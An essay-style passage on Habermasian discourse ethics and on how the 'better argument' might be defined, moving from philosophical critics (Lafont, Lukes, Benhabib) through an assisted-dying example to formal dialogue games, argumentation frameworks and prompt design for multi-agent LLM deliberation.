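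In the essay collection *Wahrheit und Rechtfertigung* (1999), Habermas gave up his consensus theory of truth and granted that even a statement people would accept under ideal conditions may be false. In one of the essays, "Rightness versus Truth", he denied that the same holds for moral norms. He argued that the social world consists of relationships that people create and maintain, so a norm has nothing outside discourse to correspond to. For a norm to be right means only that people would agree on it under ideal conditions. Participants still look for a single right answer, as they would with a factual question. According to Habermas, people cannot choose the structure of the argument through which they have to find and produce their norms.

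Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, accepts the new view of truth and thinks Habermas should have extended it to morality. Her argument depends on what "ideal conditions" means.

Ideal speech conditions might be ones that people could at least approach, in which nobody is excluded or coerced and everyone uses the available information. The farmers could then meet these conditions in full and still fail to foresee that their rule will ruin a village downstream in twenty years, or fail to think of a fairer rule. If their agreement makes the rule right anyway, then whatever a group decides is right for that group at that time. Tugendhat holds this position, which implies that the farmers could not later say they had been mistaken.

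Suppose instead that ideal conditions include whatever it takes to guarantee a correct answer. The participants would then need to know all the consequences, everybody's interests, and everything people might later learn by arguing. The definition becomes true but empty, since it amounts only to the claim that a norm is right if people who cannot be wrong about it would accept it. Nobody can describe such conditions by specifying who may speak and who must listen. Participants who make no mistakes would also have no use for discussion, because people accept its demands in order to correct mistakes.

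Lafont finds support in Habermas's earlier writing. He had said that a norm that passes the universalization test carries an index of time and knowledge, because the participants can use only the information and reasons they have. She replies that such an index can apply to a norm's justification but not to its rightness. For example, we do not say that a discriminatory rule was just until somebody noticed whom it harmed.

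She proposes instead that a norm is right if it is equally in everyone's interest, whether or not anyone has found this out. Discourse then provides the best available support for calling a norm right, until someone raises a new objection. Her view requires that all human beings share some interests that nobody could give up and remain a rational being. She considers it an open empirical question whether such interests exist. Her realism does not add strange moral objects to the world, she says, because realists and antirealists both accept that people have interests and disagree only about whether any of those interests are common to everyone.

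Lafont's version restores the natural order of explanation, and it explains how we can discover that a rule we sincerely agreed on was unfair. Habermas traced the assumption of a single right answer to a "decision" to treat rightness, like truth, as a matter of yes or no. He then added that the word "decision" was misleading, but Lafont notes that he offered no other explanation.

López de Lizaga (2008) replies in *Ética del discurso y realismo moral* that her realism creates problems that are hard to solve within discourse ethics. He looks to the procedure itself for the difference between a rational agreement and a compromise of interests. That difference counters Tugendhat's suggestion that the parties merely share out power. But a procedure can distinguish people who are convinced from people who are bargaining without showing that the convinced are right.

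Neither side of this debate has a neutral definition of the better argument. For Lafont, the better argument is the one that correctly shows a norm to be equally in everyone's interest. By this definition, an argument that some acts are wrong regardless of anyone's interests can never be the better one. People who accept her definition may still disagree over which interests nobody can rationally give up. Even the interest in staying alive is open to dispute, since martyrs give up their lives for their beliefs.

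### Actual and idealized participants

The political theorist Steven Lukes (1982), in *Of Gods and Demons*, attacked the claim that people can ground moral judgments rationally and resolve moral disagreements by reason. He asked who the participants in the ideal discussion are supposed to be. Actual people with their present values may never agree, however freely they speak, while idealized people will agree, but only because whoever idealized them built the answer into them.

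A family might believe that water belongs to the descendants of those who dug the channels, while their neighbor believes it should go to whoever needs it most. Even if nobody threatens anybody and each side understands the other perfectly, they could still be arguing in ten years. A theorist who wants them to agree could give them more information, but this is unlikely to help, since they don't disagree about the facts. Making them logically consistent might clear up some confusions, but a person can apply either principle consistently. Making them impartial would probably work if "impartial" means that nobody's claim counts for more because their ancestors dug the channels. But that definition rejects the family's principle before the discussion begins.

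Habermas can reply that his participants start with their actual values and revise them as they talk, so neither description fits them. The farmer, for example, realized that he cared less about his orchard than about keeping the farm in the family. A critic who treats people's values as fixed underestimates how much a discussion can change them.

However, people also give up their principles because they are tired, outnumbered or flattered, so we need a standard to distinguish learning from giving in. The rules against coercion and deceit identify some cases of giving in, but they don't help when a daughter of the family drops the principle sincerely and under no pressure, and her brothers insist that she has made a mistake. We could say she has learned something only if we thought that the principle of need was better, or at least that the reasons that moved her were good. This brings back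 Lukes's dilemma in a milder form. Gaon (1998) makes a related charge in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, that Habermas either presupposes an abstract speaker, free of any particular tradition, or begs the question.

### Equal respect as a moral premise

Benhabib thinks that anyone who accepts the rules of discourse, which give every speaker equal rights, has already accepted the moral principle that every human being deserves equal respect. In *Situating the Self* she defends universal respect as one of the legacies of modernity, along with individual autonomy and democratic participation. But she denies that philosophers can find a standpoint outside history from which to prove the principle.

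Carlson (1995) recounts that Benhabib described the critics of discourse ethics as leaving it a choice between triviality and inconsistency. On their view, a purely formal procedure yields nothing definite, while one that yields definite results must contain substantive assumptions about people and their institutions, which contradicts the claim that it is purely formal. Benhabib responds by acknowledging the assumptions and dropping any remaining claim to derive them from the conditions of speech as such. In *In Defense of Universalism*, a reply to her critics two years after the book, Benhabib (1994) observed that the basic content of universal respect and human rights had become less controversial than the possibility of justifying it rationally. Even a skeptic about philosophical foundations such as Richard Rorty would accept some version of the principles.

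Habermas holds that people who argue have already granted one another equal standing, so they cannot reject it as a mere legacy of modern Europe. He takes seriously the suspicion that principle U contains European prejudices, but he thinks an appeal to what arguing involves should dispel it, because people argue in every culture and no other practice could replace argument in solving problems.

Habermas's reply works well against a landowner who tries to convince his tenants that their opinions do not matter, because he is seeking their agreement while telling them it is worthless. It works less well if the landowners meet among themselves to discuss whether the tenants should have any water. They treat one another as equals, and nothing they do in the meeting contradicts that. To show that they are inconsistent, Habermas has to add that anyone who calls a norm right claims to be able to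 justify it to everyone it affects. Perhaps that is what "right" means to most of us. But the landowners might say that they owe a justification only to their peers. If that is a mistake, it is a moral one, not a failure to understand what an argument is.

Wellmer clarified the gap by distinguishing duties of reason from moral duties. Duties of reason concern arguments, regardless of who makes them, while moral duties concern people, regardless of what they argue. A professor who ignores a good objection because a student raised it is being irrational. But if she answered the objection and then unfairly barred the student from the next seminar, she would wrong the student without violating any duty to consider arguments.

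Habermas's defense against the charge of circularity also makes this reply harder to sustain. If the equality of speakers is only a rule of argument, as he says there, the moral content of U has to come from somewhere else, and Habermas does bring in further assumptions. He illustrates the path to U with people who have lost their common traditions but already agree on a great deal: they still regard their conflicts as moral ones that reason can resolve, and they have decided against both violence and compromise. He also says they will probably be satisfied with U as long as it does not lead to counterintuitive results, but to recognize such a result they need moral judgments that they did not get from U.

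Equal respect is about as widely shared as any moral principle, and none of this is an objection to it. But a definition of "better argument" based on equal respect is neutral only among people who accept that principle. That may be enough for many disputes, since the parties often accept it. Benhabib also requires less of the discussion. She cares less about reaching a final consensus than about maintaining the relationships in which people keep giving one another reasons.

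### Testimony and stories

According to Scudder (2015), the political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders both held that requiring contributions to take the form of rational argument is not neutral, because it favors people who already have power, including white men, and excludes groups who communicate through emotional speech or rhetoric. In "Against Deliberation", Sanders (1997) granted that it seems irrational to oppose deliberation, since it means settling conflicts by offering one another reasons. She proposed testimony instead, where people describe their perspective in their own words without having to present it as a contribution to the common good. Young wanted to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to argument.

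Suppose an agronomist presents the farmers with a table of expected losses, and then a widow from downstream describes the summer when her channel ran dry and she fetched water from the churchyard after dark so that her neighbors would not see her. Her story has no premises or conclusion, so a judge who scores contributions as arguments will prefer the table. But her story gives a reason to change the rule that is missing from the table, because it shows that a household with enough water on paper may be getting it in a way that humiliates them.

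A judge may undervalue the widow's speech because he does not recognize a story as a reason, or because he does not take widows seriously. Broadening the definition of a reason addresses only the first problem. The political scientists Lupia and Norton later argued that inequality is present in the language people deliberate in, which suggests that admitting more kinds of speech will not by itself make the speakers equal.

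Many deliberative theorists responded by widening the standard. John Dryzek, for instance, accepted stories and rhetoric as long as they coerce no one and connect a particular experience to something more general. This departed little from Habermas's rules, which had always allowed participants to express their attitudes, desires and needs. The widow's story passes the test easily if it shows what happens to any household at the end of a channel.

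The wider standard makes a discussion less likely to miss something important, but it leaves the judge with more to decide. The owner of the upstream estate can also tell a moving story, about a father who lost everything in a drought, and the judge has to decide which of the two experiences bears on the rule and how much. The demand for a connection to something general is not quite neutral either. It is easier to meet for a person who asks for what anyone in her position should have than for a person who says that this spring is sacred to his people and makes no claim about springs in general.

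### Four tests of an argument about assisted dying

Definitions of the better argument can be thin or substantive. A thin definition uses only features that people on both sides can check without first settling their moral dispute, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A substantive definition also specifies which reasons count or how much they weigh. The difference matters most when everyone accepts the principle of equal respect but still disagrees.

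Assisted dying is such a dispute. Suppose the doctors, patients and relatives at a hospital are discussing whether a doctor may give a lethal drug to a competent, terminally ill adult who has repeatedly asked for it. One side appeals to the sanctity of life:

1. It is always wrong to help end an innocent human life intentionally.
2. A doctor who supplies the drug intentionally helps to end an innocent human life.
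3. So it is wrong for a doctor to supply the drug.

The other side appeals to the patient's interests:

1. A doctor may do what a competent patient asks if it is in the patient's interests on balance and does no serious harm to others.
2. For some of these patients, an earlier death is in their interests on balance and does no serious harm to others.
3. So a doctor may supply the drug to these patients.

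Both sides can claim to respect the patient, but one takes respect to forbid ending her life and the other takes it to forbid overriding her judgment about that life.

Each argument's conclusion follows from its premises, so if "better" means "logically valid", the two are equally good. Logicians call a valid argument with true premises sound, and these two cannot both be sound, because their conclusions conflict. But to find out which one is unsound, the participants have to decide whether the moral premises are true, which is what they disagree about. Checking for validity can still expose a missing premise. The argument that assisted dying must be wrong because it is illegal needs a further premise that few people would defend once they saw it written down.

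One could instead define the better argument as the one that survives objections. This test is effective against factual premises. Critics of assisted dying worry that frail patients will ask to die to spare their families trouble. Supporters can point to waiting periods, interviews, and records from places that allow the practice. If the records showed widespread pressure on patients, the claim that nobody else suffers serious harm would be hard to defend, and both sides could see why.

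It does less well with the moral premises. Supporters object that doctors already switch off ventilators when patients ask them to, and that the patients die. Opponents answer that a doctor who does this is stopping a treatment the patient has refused and need not intend her death. Supporters find this unconvincing, because the patient wants to die and the doctor knows she will. Whether the answer succeeds depends on whether the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it matters morally. Opponents think it matters a great deal, while supporters think it matters little or not at all.

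So the survival test leaves the dispute open unless somebody rules on what counts as a good answer. Suppose a judge counts only harm to someone's interests as an objection. The suffering of patients who cannot get the drug is then a serious objection to the sanctity argument, while the objection that killing is wrong in itself does not count against the other side. The test now depends on a moral judgment, and that judgment has decided the case. Value-based argumentation frameworks, a family of formal models, make such rulings explicit by ranking the values at stake for each audience. A program that names the winner of a simulated debate also has to rely on some ruling of this kind.

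Defining the better argument as the one that those present accept produces a decision, but the decision depends on who is present. After hearing the same arguments, a majority might reject assisted dying in a hospital run by a religious order and approve it at a meeting of a patients' association. If the participants need unanimity, a single dissenter can keep the existing rule in force, whatever it is. The result reflects the composition of the group as much as the quality of the arguments, even though the test seems to make few moral assumptions because it takes no view on which reasons count. Tugendhat could defend the test as a fair way to share power, which is different from finding the better argument.

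Principle U is more demanding, because everyone concerned must be able to accept the norm's consequences for each person's interests and value-orientations. If we concentrate on interests, the supporters have an advantage. A patient in pain has an interest at stake, and so does a frail patient who fears pressure from her relatives. The claim that killing is wrong in itself is not about anyone's interests. It can be considered only as a fact about the people who believe it, for example that they would be distressed to live in a society that permits the practice. But they said that it would be wrong even if nobody were distressed. Benhabib regarded U as redundant for related reasons, and thought that it mainly added to principle D a confusing element of consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong.

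If value-orientations count in full, however, neither a norm permitting assisted dying nor one forbidding it passes. A devout nurse could not accept the first, and a patient who expects to spend her last weeks fighting for breath could not accept the second. Whether a doctor may supply the drug then depends on the default. He may if people are allowed to do anything that no valid norm forbids, but not if the general ban on killing stands until everyone can accept an exception. Choosing a default therefore settles the dispute, and Principle U does not determine which one is correct.

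Wellmer raised a further problem with U in general terms. U concerns the consequences of everyone observing a norm, but a norm that suits a world of perfect compliance may be a bad one for ours. If every doctor and relative respected the safeguards on assisted dying, no patient would die under pressure. Many opponents fear that people will not respect them. A participant who considers only the consequences of general observance has to leave this fear out, although both sides would normally think it relevant.

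Habermas recognized that some disputes of this kind may have no moral solution. Writing about abortion in 1991, he considered the possibility that people's descriptions of the problem are inseparable from their understanding of who they are. Abortion would then be what he called an ethical question, about how a particular person or community should live, and the remaining moral question would be how people who answer it differently can live together on fair terms. For assisted dying, this would probably mean letting each patient decide for herself, which is what supporters already want. Opponents believe that a doctor who kills a patient wrongs her whatever she thinks about it, so for them, treating the question as ethical would amount to losing the argument.

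## Discourse rules in formal dialogue protocols

In the 1990s, computer scientists began to write some of Alexy's rules as programs. They chose disputes that looked easier to settle than the one over assisted dying, such as which of two lenders has first claim on a ship, or whether a chemical causes cancer. The participants supplied arguments in a formal language, and the program checked each contribution against the rules and tracked the state of the debate. Unlike language models, these programs did not generate arguments themselves.

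### Dialogue games

A dialogue game is a set of rules for a conversation, precise enough for a computer to apply. It has four parts:

- **Moves** are the kinds of contribution a player can make, such as claiming, questioning, conceding and retracting.
- **Reply rules** determine which moves may follow which.
- **Commitment stores** are public lists, one for each player, of the statements that the player has put forward or conceded and has not withdrawn.
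- **Termination rules** determine when the game ends and, in some games, who has won.

Suppose an upstream farmer claims that equal cuts are unfair. A downstream farmer may concede the claim, deny it or ask for a reason. If he concedes it, the claim enters his commitment store, and the program rejects any later move in which he calls equal cuts fair. If he asks for a reason, the upstream farmer has to give an argument, and its premises enter her store, where he can challenge them one at a time.

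The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced commitment stores around 1970, in his work on fallacies. A commitment store records the statements a player has to answer for. She need not believe them, since people often concede a point for the sake of argument.

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam, also works with public commitments. It divides a discussion into four stages, in which the parties identify their disagreement, agree on rules and starting points, argue, and work out who has to give way. It treats breaches of its ten rules as fallacies. Some of the rules resemble Alexy's. For example, the parties may not stop one another from advancing or doubting a standpoint, and they must defend their own standpoints when asked.

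The closure rule goes further than any rule Habermas adopted. A party whose defense fails must retract the standpoint, and a party facing a conclusive defense must retract the doubt. But whether a defense is conclusive depends on the starting points and forms of argument that the parties accept. If the farmers agree that water should go to whoever needs it most, the rule can end a dispute about who that is, but not the dispute between the neighbor who argues from need and the family who argue from descent, because they never agreed on a starting point.

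### The Pleadings Game

Thomas Gordon, a computer scientist at the German National Research Center for Computer Science, first presented his dialogue game for lawyers in 1993 and gave the full version in *The Pleadings Game* (Gordon, 1994). The game models civil pleading, the stage of a lawsuit in which the two parties establish what they disagree about before trial.

Gordon took five rules from Alexy's book on legal argument, which numbers them differently from Habermas's essay. Three correspond to rules Habermas adopted: the ban on self-contradiction (1.1), the demand to treat like cases alike (1.2) and the right to question any assertion (3.2a). The other two assign the burden of argument. Speakers must give reasons when asked, unless they can justify a refusal, and a speaker who has given an argument must add to it only if someone offers a counterargument.

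Most of these rules became narrower when Gordon formalized them. He counts two cases as alike if both satisfy the conditions of a rule that the speaker has conceded. This makes the requirement easy to check, but only because the wording of the rule already determines which similarities matter. Gordon also limited the right to question assertions to the two parties and barred them from denying anything known to follow from their own claims. He changed Alexy's duty to give reasons into a permission.

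The program records which of each party's statements are open, conceded or denied. Players have ten possible moves. They can concede a claim, an argument or a rebuttal, deny a claim or a denial, or declare a legal rule. The other four moves are defenses, such as supporting a denied claim with an argument or rebutting the opponent's argument. On each turn, a player must keep answering until none of the opponent's relevant statements is open. The game ends when a player begins a turn with no relevant statements left to answer.

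In Gordon's example, Smith and Jones have each lent Miller money for an oil tanker, and Miller has defaulted on both loans. Smith claims to have "perfected" his security interest in the ship, which roughly means that he took the steps needed to make it legally effective. The game then runs as follows:

1. Jones denies the claim.
2. Smith argues that a lender can perfect an interest in goods by taking possession of them, and that he has possession of the ship.
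3. Jones denies that Smith has possession and that a ship counts as goods. He adds that under the Ship Mortgage Act a lender has to file a financing statement.
4. Smith replies that the commercial code he relies on is newer than the Act, and that newer law takes precedence.
5. Jones answers that the Act is federal law, which takes precedence over state law even if the state law is newer.
6. Smith concedes this last point.

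Nothing relevant is left to answer, so the Pleadings Game ends in a draw with six issues unresolved, including whether Smith has the ship and whether he filed the statement. Smith would have won only if his opponent had conceded enough that no issues remained and his main claim followed from the parties' concessions.

After a draw, the case goes to a second, simpler game that represents the trial. The judge must address the parties' relevant arguments and may not introduce new ones, but is free to accept or reject each disputed claim. Gordon admits that this gives the court too much discretion. The rules he took from Alexy narrow the dispute, but a human adjudicator still has to decide who has the better argument on the remaining issues.

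Gordon saw no way to formalize the rule that speakers may assert only what they believe, but he did try to discourage bad faith. A party who has denied a claim may not later use it as a premise, which deters stubborn denials. But a program cannot distinguish a stubborn denial from an honest one, so the rule also binds a party who denied the claim in good faith and was later convinced by the other side's argument for it. Players also cannot retract their claims. These restrictions make sense in a lawsuit, where one side may profit from delay. In a discourse of Habermas's kind, they would penalize people for changing their minds, which is much of the reason for holding such a discourse.

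### The Risk Agora and the deliberation dialogue

Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons, then at the University of Liverpool, applied Alexy's rules to science in *Risk Agoras*, a conference paper from 2000 that appeared online in 2013 (McBurney and Parsons, 2013). The paper described a system for debates about whether a given chemical causes cancer. They drew on Habermas to model scientists who accept or reject arguments based only on the arguments' force. They left out Alexy's rules for ethical matters, and also his rules about relevance, since each debate concerned a single chemical.

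A participant can propose a claim with a label for how well supported it is, such as "plausible" or "confirmed". Anyone else can then query it, and the proposer must immediately show an argument made up of premises, a chain of inferences and a label for the strength of each part. The others may contest any part, including the rules of inference. The proposer can respond by defending, qualifying or retracting the claim. The table compares the two systems with the rules Habermas adopted.

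| Rule | Pleadings Game | Risk Agora |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 No self-contradiction | Applies to the known consequences of a party's claims | Bars asserting a claim and its negation, unless the speaker first retracts one |
| 1.2 Like cases alike | A conceded rule covers every case that meets its conditions | No counterpart |
| 1.3 Same meanings | Both parties use one formal language | Taking part entails accepting a common language and common labels |
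| 2.1 Sincerity | Left out as impossible to formalize | No counterpart, but a speaker must have an argument for what she asserts |
| 2.2 Reasons for changing the subject | Players may argue only about live issues | Left out |
| 3.1 Access | Plaintiff and defendant only | Open to anyone |
| 3.2a Questioning | Parties may deny each other's claims, within limits | Anyone may challenge any part of an argument |
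| 3.2b Introducing assertions | Mainly in answer to the opponent | At any time, with an argument |
| 3.2c Expressing needs | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| 3.3 No coercion | No counterpart | No counterpart |

McBurney and Parsons prove that their system has all the properties they wanted, including that anyone may participate. They match most of the properties to particular moves, but for open participation they refer to the design of the system as a whole. The proof shows that no rule in the program keeps anyone out, but a worker at the chemical plant might still stay out because she cannot write her evidence in formal logic or is afraid of her employer.

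Neither system has a move for expressing needs. In Habermas's account, needs supply the backing for norms, so this omission would matter a great deal in a moral discourse, though it matters little in a debate about rats and tumors. McBurney and Parsons noted that the Agora would have to represent the value of expected consequences if it were used to decide what to do.

They then designed a dialogue game for such decisions with the philosopher David Hitchcock, and published it in full in 2007 as "The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue". It has eight stages: open, inform, propose, consider, revise, recommend, confirm and close. In the inform stage, participants share their goals, constraints and perspectives, and they can return to earlier stages when a proposal raises something new. The farmers could use this game to discuss their drought rule, and a farmer who needs water for his orchard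 could say so in the inform stage. Every participant must confirm a decision. This resembles the joint acceptance in principle U, but the protocol records a confirmation in the same way whether the farmer was convinced or just wanted the discussion to end.

### Required beliefs and public commitments

Another group of engineers did write the sincerity rule into a protocol. In the late 1990s, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) drew up a standard language for messages between programs. Its basic assertion is called "inform". Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, set out the condition under which a speaker *s* may inform a hearer *h* that *p*:

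B(s, p) ∧ ¬B(s, Bif(h, p) ∨ Uif(h, p))

B(s, p) means that the speaker believes *p*. The rest of the formula means that the speaker does not believe the hearer already has a view on *p*, whether firm or uncertain. The message is intended to make the hearer believe *p* too. A program that sends "inform" without believing the content misuses the language.

Nobody outside a program can check what it believes. If a shipping company's program informs a customer's program that a cargo has left port, the customer sees only the message. A standards body could not certify the sender without inspecting its code, and even then it would have to decide which part of the code counts as a belief. The computer scientist Munindar Singh made this objection in 1998. He proposed that the meaning of a message should depend on what the sender publicly commits to by sending it.

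Singh took his list of commitments from Habermas's validity claims. A program that tells another that the cargo has sailed commits itself to the statement being true, to believing it, and to being justified in making it. These commitments go on record. If the cargo is still on the quay, the customer can show, without knowing the sender's internal states, that the sender broke the first commitment. If the sender cannot offer evidence when asked, that counts against the third.

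The second commitment, to sincerity, remains as hard to check as before. An observer knows that the sender has made it but, as in Habermas's account, can judge only from later behavior whether the sender has kept it. Singh's proposal therefore works best when the speakers will meet again and have a reputation to lose.

Checking whether a statement is true is also a poor way to check whether the speaker is sincere, as an example from Icard and colleagues shows. They adapt Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which fascist soldiers question a prisoner, Pablo, about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. In the adapted version, he first says, falsely, that Ramon is in Madrid. Pressed again, he names the cemetery, meaning to deceive them, but Ramon happens to be there and the soldiers kill him. A truth test would accept this second lie but reject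 an outdated address that a speaker gave honestly.

Icard and colleagues wrote a program that tells these cases apart. It compares each statement with two lists, one of the speaker's beliefs and one of the facts, and sorts statements into four types:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker believes it** | Objective truth | Erroneous truth |
| **Speaker does not believe it** | Erroneous lie | Objective lie |

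The sincerity rule is easy to apply in this program only because the programmers wrote the list of Pablo's beliefs. Nobody has such a list for a person or a language model. The program also treats any claim missing from the list as one the speaker believes is false, so it cannot represent a speaker who asserts something without having a view on it. Role-playing agents may be speakers of this kind.

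The moral theories that the program applies disagree about Pablo's two lies, one about Madrid and one about the cemetery, even when his beliefs are fully known. A Kantian rule against dishonesty forbids both. Benjamin Constant, who disputed the matter with Kant in the 1790s, held that murderers have no right to the truth, which permits both. A theory that judges lies by their actual consequences permits only the one about Madrid. The programmers then replaced the soldiers with a friend who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Ramon. In this case, one version of Constant's principle forbids Pablo to lie because the friend has not forfeited the right to the truth, while another allows it because honesty would do more harm.

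None of this is an objection to rule 2.1, which applies to discourse and not to interrogations. But a designer who wants to penalize insincerity in other conversations too has to decide when insincerity is wrong, and moral theories disagree about that.

### How attacks determine which arguments stand

The Risk Agora has its own rule for grading claims. A claim is "plausible" once someone has given a consistent argument for it, "probable" if nobody has argued for the opposite conclusion, and "confirmed" if nobody has attacked its premises either. In McBurney and Parsons's example, one participant argues that a hypothetical chemical causes cancer in rats and therefore in humans, and the claim becomes "confirmed". Another objects that the human body produces the chemical naturally and that such chemicals do not cause cancer, which makes the claim and its negation both "plausible". A third participant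 points out that rats also produce the chemical naturally and still get cancer from it, so the objection rests on a false generalization.

This reply should help the original claim, but neither label changes. The rule depends only on whether anyone has made a contrary argument, so an objection counts against the claim just as much after someone has refuted it. McBurney and Parsons mention other rules a community could use, including a majority vote and taking the lowest label that any supporter of the claim assigns.

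The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a theory in 1995 that handles refuted objections better. An abstract argumentation framework, in Dung's sense, consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The theory ignores what the arguments are about. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. The grounded extension is the set of arguments that one reaches by the following procedure:

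1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Add every argument that the accepted ones defend.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing to add.

In the debate about the chemical, nothing attacks the point about rats, so it is the first argument added to the grounded extension. It attacks the objection, which is the only attacker of the original argument, so the original argument is added next. The grounded extension contains these two arguments but not the objection, as one would expect.

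Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, and people who disagree about everything else can check the calculation. This makes it look like a neutral definition of the winning arguments, but it often yields no winner. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the grounded extension contains neither. Dung also defined preferred extensions, the largest sets of arguments that do not attack one another and that defend all their members. This example has two, one for each argument, so each side has a defensible position and the theory does not determine which one wins.

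Someone also has to list the attacks. In the dispute over assisted dying, an analyst who records the opponents' reply about ventilators as an attack, but not the supporters' doubt about that reply, has favored the opponents before the calculation starts.

### Two rankings of the same arguments

Suppose two people argue about income tax, one appealing to equality and the other to the reward of enterprise. Each might accept that the other has a point but not change their mind, because they care more about their own value. Bench-Capon uses this example in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* to motivate an extension of Dung's theory, and he developed the extension further in a 2003 journal article. He follows the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that an argument's force comes from the values of its audience.

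A value-based framework labels each argument with the value that it promotes or protects. An audience is defined by how it ranks those values. An attack by argument A on argument B succeeds unless the audience ranks B's value above A's, so it also succeeds when the two arguments share a value or the audience ranks neither value above the other. One then deletes the failed attacks and works out which arguments stand, as in Dung's theory.

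The dispute over assisted dying can serve as an example. Suppose the people at the hospital are discussing a particular patient and have put forward four arguments:

1. The doctor may supply the drug, because the patient is competent and has asked for it. (Value: autonomy)
2. The doctor may not supply the drug, because it is wrong to help end an innocent life intentionally. (Value: life)
3. The patient's request does not count, because she may have made it under pressure from her family. (Value: autonomy)
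4. Independent interviewers have established that she is under no such pressure. (Value: autonomy)

Arguments 1 and 2 attack each other, 3 attacks 1, and 4 attacks 3. Nothing attacks 4, so it stands and 3 falls. What happens to 1 and 2 depends on the ranking:

| Ranking | Attack that fails | Arguments that stand |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 |
| Autonomy above life | 2 on 1 | 1 and 4 |
| Life above autonomy | 1 on 2 | 2 and 4 |

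The doctor may supply the drug under the first ranking but not under the second. The arguments, the attacks and the method of calculation are the same in both cases. A program given only the attacks between arguments therefore cannot determine whether 1 or 2 is the better argument. It also needs a ranking of autonomy and life, and the people at the hospital disagree about that ranking.

The example shows only that the formula cannot decide between the rankings, not that they are equally good. Someone who thinks that life matters more than autonomy can say that argument 2 is better and that people with the other ranking are wrong, without contradicting the calculation. The example also leaves open whether either side would revise its ranking after further discussion, because the framework takes an audience's ranking as given.

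Argument 4 stands under both rankings. If the interviewers had not done their work and argument 4 were missing, argument 3 would stand and argument 1 would fall, leaving argument 2 with no successful attacker. The doctor then could not supply the drug, even for an audience that puts autonomy first. A disagreement about values therefore affects the verdict only after somebody has answered the worry about pressure.

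Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if it stands under every ranking of the values, and "subjectively acceptable" if it stands under only some. He considers his main result to be that objectively acceptable arguments exist even when people's values conflict. His example concerns two diabetics, Hal and Carla. Hal has lost his insulin and is about to fall into a coma, so he enters Carla's empty house and takes some of hers. The participants argue about whether he must compensate her, and the values are life and property. Because Carla may need the insulin herself, the argument that Hal must compensate her stands whether one ranks life above property or the reverse.

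If Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic, her life is not in danger and the verdict depends on the ranking. The verdict changes again if someone objects that another diabetic may rely on her stock. She might have plenty, but Hal could not have known that. With these arguments added, the case for compensation is again acceptable under both rankings. "Objectively acceptable" means acceptable to every audience given the arguments made so far. A new argument can change that status, much as Habermas allows a new objection to reopen an agreement.

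Bench-Capon also gives rules to help a party who dislikes the current result find the most useful argument to attack. These rules are equally useful to someone who wants to win and someone who wants to know what is right, and the framework treats their contributions alike.

More values give audiences more ways to disagree. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) includes an example with three values, which an audience can rank in six ways. In the model in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), each agent has its own ranking, and each ranking produces its own network of successful attacks, so the group needs a way to combine them to reach one verdict. If the religious hospital and the patients' association each choose a ranking by majority vote, they will probably get different winners from the same four arguments.

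The participants can also argue about the ranking itself. In 2009 the computer scientist Sanjay Modgil proposed a framework in which an argument can attack an attack, for example by giving a reason to put life above autonomy. Gordon's lenders similarly argued about whether newer law or higher law takes precedence, and they could settle the question because both accepted that federal law outranks state law. If the people at the hospital share no such principle, the arguments for the two rankings attack each other just as arguments 1 and 2 did. The grounded extension still contains argument 4, but the question about the drug stays open unless whoever runs the program enters a ranking.

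## Discourse rules in prompts and turn-taking code

The lenders in Gordon's Pleadings Game had to argue in a formal language, which few farmers could do. Language models remove that obstacle by letting agents state and answer complaints in ordinary English. But ordinary English is much harder for a program to check. The Pleadings Game could reject a contradiction because it could calculate what followed from each party's claims. A program that passes paragraphs between agents can check little except who wrote them and how long they are.

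Designers of simulated debates have written some conditions of discourse into prompts and others into the code that assigns turns. They have left several out, sometimes explaining why.

### Ideals of deliberation in Plurals

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for simulated deliberation. A user creates agents, gives them personas and places them in a "structure", which determines whose responses each agent sees. In an ensemble, the agents answer separately. In a chain, each agent reads what earlier agents wrote, and in a debate, two agents alternate. In a graph, the user specifies the connections between agents. The personas can be based on the American National Election Studies, a survey of United States citizens. The program picks a respondent at random and turns that person's answers into a description for the prompt.

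The agents also receive instructions on how to treat one another's responses. To write these, Ashkinaze and colleagues started from a list of deliberative ideals by the political scientist André Bächtiger and others. The list distinguishes a first generation of theorists, including Habermas, who stressed rational argument and consensus, from a second generation who also valued testimony, storytelling and a clearer understanding of disagreements. Two team members decided whether each ideal was relevant to AI agents and wrote instructions for the ones they kept.

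| Ideal | Included? | Instruction, or reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Yes | Both generations: respect each other's viewpoints |
| Reasons | Yes | First: give rational arguments more weight than emotional ones. Second: use empathy, and value stories, testimony and rhetoric |
| Consensus | Yes | First: reach a consensus through rational-critical debate. Second: clarify the conflict, without necessarily resolving it |
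| Common good | Yes | First: aim for the common good. Second: the same, but self-interest is acceptable within the limits of fairness |
| Equality | No | Structures deliberately give some voices more weight |
| Absence of power | No | Agents do not necessarily see who the others are |
| Publicity | No | The notion does not apply to AI agents |
| Accountability | No | Agents do not make decisions |
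| Sincerity | No | AI agents have no notion of sincerity |

The library omits equality because of its purpose. In one of its sample programs, four agents review an email about an incident at work. One agent, a simulated woman, sends her comments to a personnel manager, a public relations officer and a new employee, but receives none of theirs. A user might want this if he thinks her colleagues would otherwise ignore her. By Habermas's conditions, this arrangement is unequal in both directions, since she has more influence than the others but cannot answer their criticism. A user could treat the agents more equally by putting them in a chain that runs several times and having the program shuffle their order each time.

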